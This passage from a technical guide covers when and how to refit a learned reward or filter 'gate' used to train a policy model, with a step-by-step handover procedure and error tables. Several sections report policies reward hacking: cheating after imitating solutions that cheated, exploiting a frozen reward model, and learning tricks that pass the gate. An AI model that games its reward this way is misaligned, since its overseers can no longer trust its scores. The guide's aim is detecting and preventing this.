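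Outputs that the old gate wrongly passed are valuable training examples if people have labelled them correctly, but harmful if the old gate's decision is used as the label. At the lenient threshold, 2,700 of the 3,650 passed outputs would then enter the training set wrongly labelled as good.

*Checking the Checkers* describes a similar problem in policies. Six models first learned from another model's solutions, 1.2% of which earned the reward by cheating. Two of the six then began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Keeping only the solutions that had really succeeded prevented this.

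### Freeze, refit between phases, or refit continuously

Freezing the gate keeps its scale and known errors the same, so results from different phases are easier to compare, but it also gives the policy a fixed target to exploit. In *Cooper* (2025), a policy trained against a frozen reward model reached 58% accuracy on the MATH500 test, then fell below 52% at around step 120 while its training reward jumped to nearly 1. When the reward model was updated alongside the policy, accuracy ended at 58.05%.

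That result supports refitting, but the frozen run reached about 58% before it collapsed, so stopping it in time would have given almost the same accuracy as refitting. Freezing can therefore work for a short phase if the team regularly checks new outputs against trusted labels. It is also safer when the gate only filters outputs for a reader and the policy never trains on its verdicts, although the gate can still become out of date when the policy changes.

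Continuous refitting makes sense when the policy changes too fast for new rounds of labeling to keep up. *CoRe* (2026) found that within a few hundred updates, a video generator was producing outputs that a fixed reward model scored highly regardless of quality. Its method keeps refitting the reward model on the generator's current samples.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that, without outside evidence, the gate and the policy can drift toward the same shortcuts. *Checking the Checkers* reports mixed results for rewards based on a model's certainty about its own answers. In one study, the policy exploited a frozen version of the reward near step 100, while a continuously updated version lasted the full 150 steps. In other studies, longer runs with such rewards collapsed.

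Continuous refitting also makes a threshold hard to validate. Labelling thousands of outputs takes much longer than a few training steps, so the gate has changed by the time the test is finished. Methods such as GRPO can avoid part of this problem by using the scores directly, because normalizing them within each group removes any shift or stretch of the scale. With a pass-or-fail gate, the same shift or stretch can change which outputs pass.

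For most gates used to train a policy, refitting between phases is the better compromise. Each version lasts long enough to test, and the team knows when the scale may have changed. However, each phase needs a new set of labels, and the gate can still become outdated before a phase ends. *Checking the Checkers* recommends measuring both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Taking the same measurements at the start and end of each phase would show whether the phases are too long.

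A new gate can't always undo what the policy learned from the old one. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results when they restarted the policy from its original starting point in every round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from overoptimization. The team should therefore keep earlier versions of both the policy and the gate.

### A safe handover

Suppose the team from the sample registration has finished a training phase, and about 15% of the policy's outputs are now good. It could replace the gate as follows:

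1. **Collect fresh labels.** The team draws one output from the current policy for each of 4,000 new prompts, before any gate has filtered them. As before, one random half is for choosing the threshold and the other stays sealed, with about 300 good outputs in each.
2. **Recompute the threshold.** The team applies the registered rule to the first half, for the old scorer as well as the new one, since the old gate may need only a new threshold.
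3. **Compare both gates on a bridging set.** This is an unchanged set of labelled outputs from earlier phases, including rejects, that neither gate has trained on.
4. **Choose one candidate and test it.** The team chooses by a rule it wrote down in advance, then unseals the second half. The pass marks (0.90 for recall and 0.20 for precision) are unchanged.
5. **Switch between phases.** The team records which gate produced each result and keeps the old gate and its scores.

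The prompts in step 1 must not appear in the new gate's training data. Singh and colleagues compared judges' performance on new answers to familiar questions with their performance on answers to new questions. The judges did worse on the new questions in 17 of 18 comparisons, by up to 10.2 points. A golden set that reuses training prompts could therefore make a refitted gate look much better than it is.

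The bridging set can reveal errors that the totals hide. Here is a possible result for 300 good and 300 bad outputs:

| | Old gate | New gate |
|---|---|---|
| Good outputs passed | 285 | 282 |
| Bad outputs passed | 90 | 60 |
| Total errors | 105 | 78 |

The new gate makes 27 fewer errors, but suppose 24 of its 78 errors are negative flips: nine good outputs that it now rejects and 15 bad outputs that it now passes. Someone should read all 24. If the 15 bad outputs have nothing in common, the exchange is probably worthwhile. If 12 of them use the same trick, the policy could learn to use it on every prompt. The team should then refit the gate with other examples of that trick before continuing, because refitting on the same 12 would spoil the bridging set.

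*Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) suggests that negative flips can also be counted on a collection of critical cases. For a gate, those would be the tricks that earlier policies discovered. Results on these cases are best reported separately from those on the random sample, because hand-picked cases can exaggerate a change. Zhang and Yang found that the newer Gemma judge was stricter by 0.30 standard deviations on a constructed set, but by only 0.11 on ordinary proposals, a difference that may have been due to chance.

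A bridging set can be fairly small if it only has to detect a change in scores. In Sunkavalli's study, rescoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes, and the smallest change would have needed about 100. Zhang and Yang use about 200 judge calls to check for three problems in order. They recommend withholding the new judge if it no longer distinguishes between items, rescoring old items if it has changed their ranking, and recalibrating if it has only shifted the scale. None of these samples is large enough to show that recall is at least 0.90, so the handover also needs the sealed labels.

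A team should record the old gate's scores before the switch. Sunkavalli lost access to one judge mid-study when the provider restricted it as a legacy model. A team that depends on a commercial judge could likewise become unable to compare the old gate with the new one.

The pass marks shouldn't change just because the refitted gate fails to meet one, but a mark can become too easy as the policy improves. Once the base rate of good outputs is comfortably above 20%, a gate that passes everything meets both marks, with a recall of 1 and a precision above 0.20. The expert could then read every output and still average fewer than five readings per good one, so this job would no longer need a gate.
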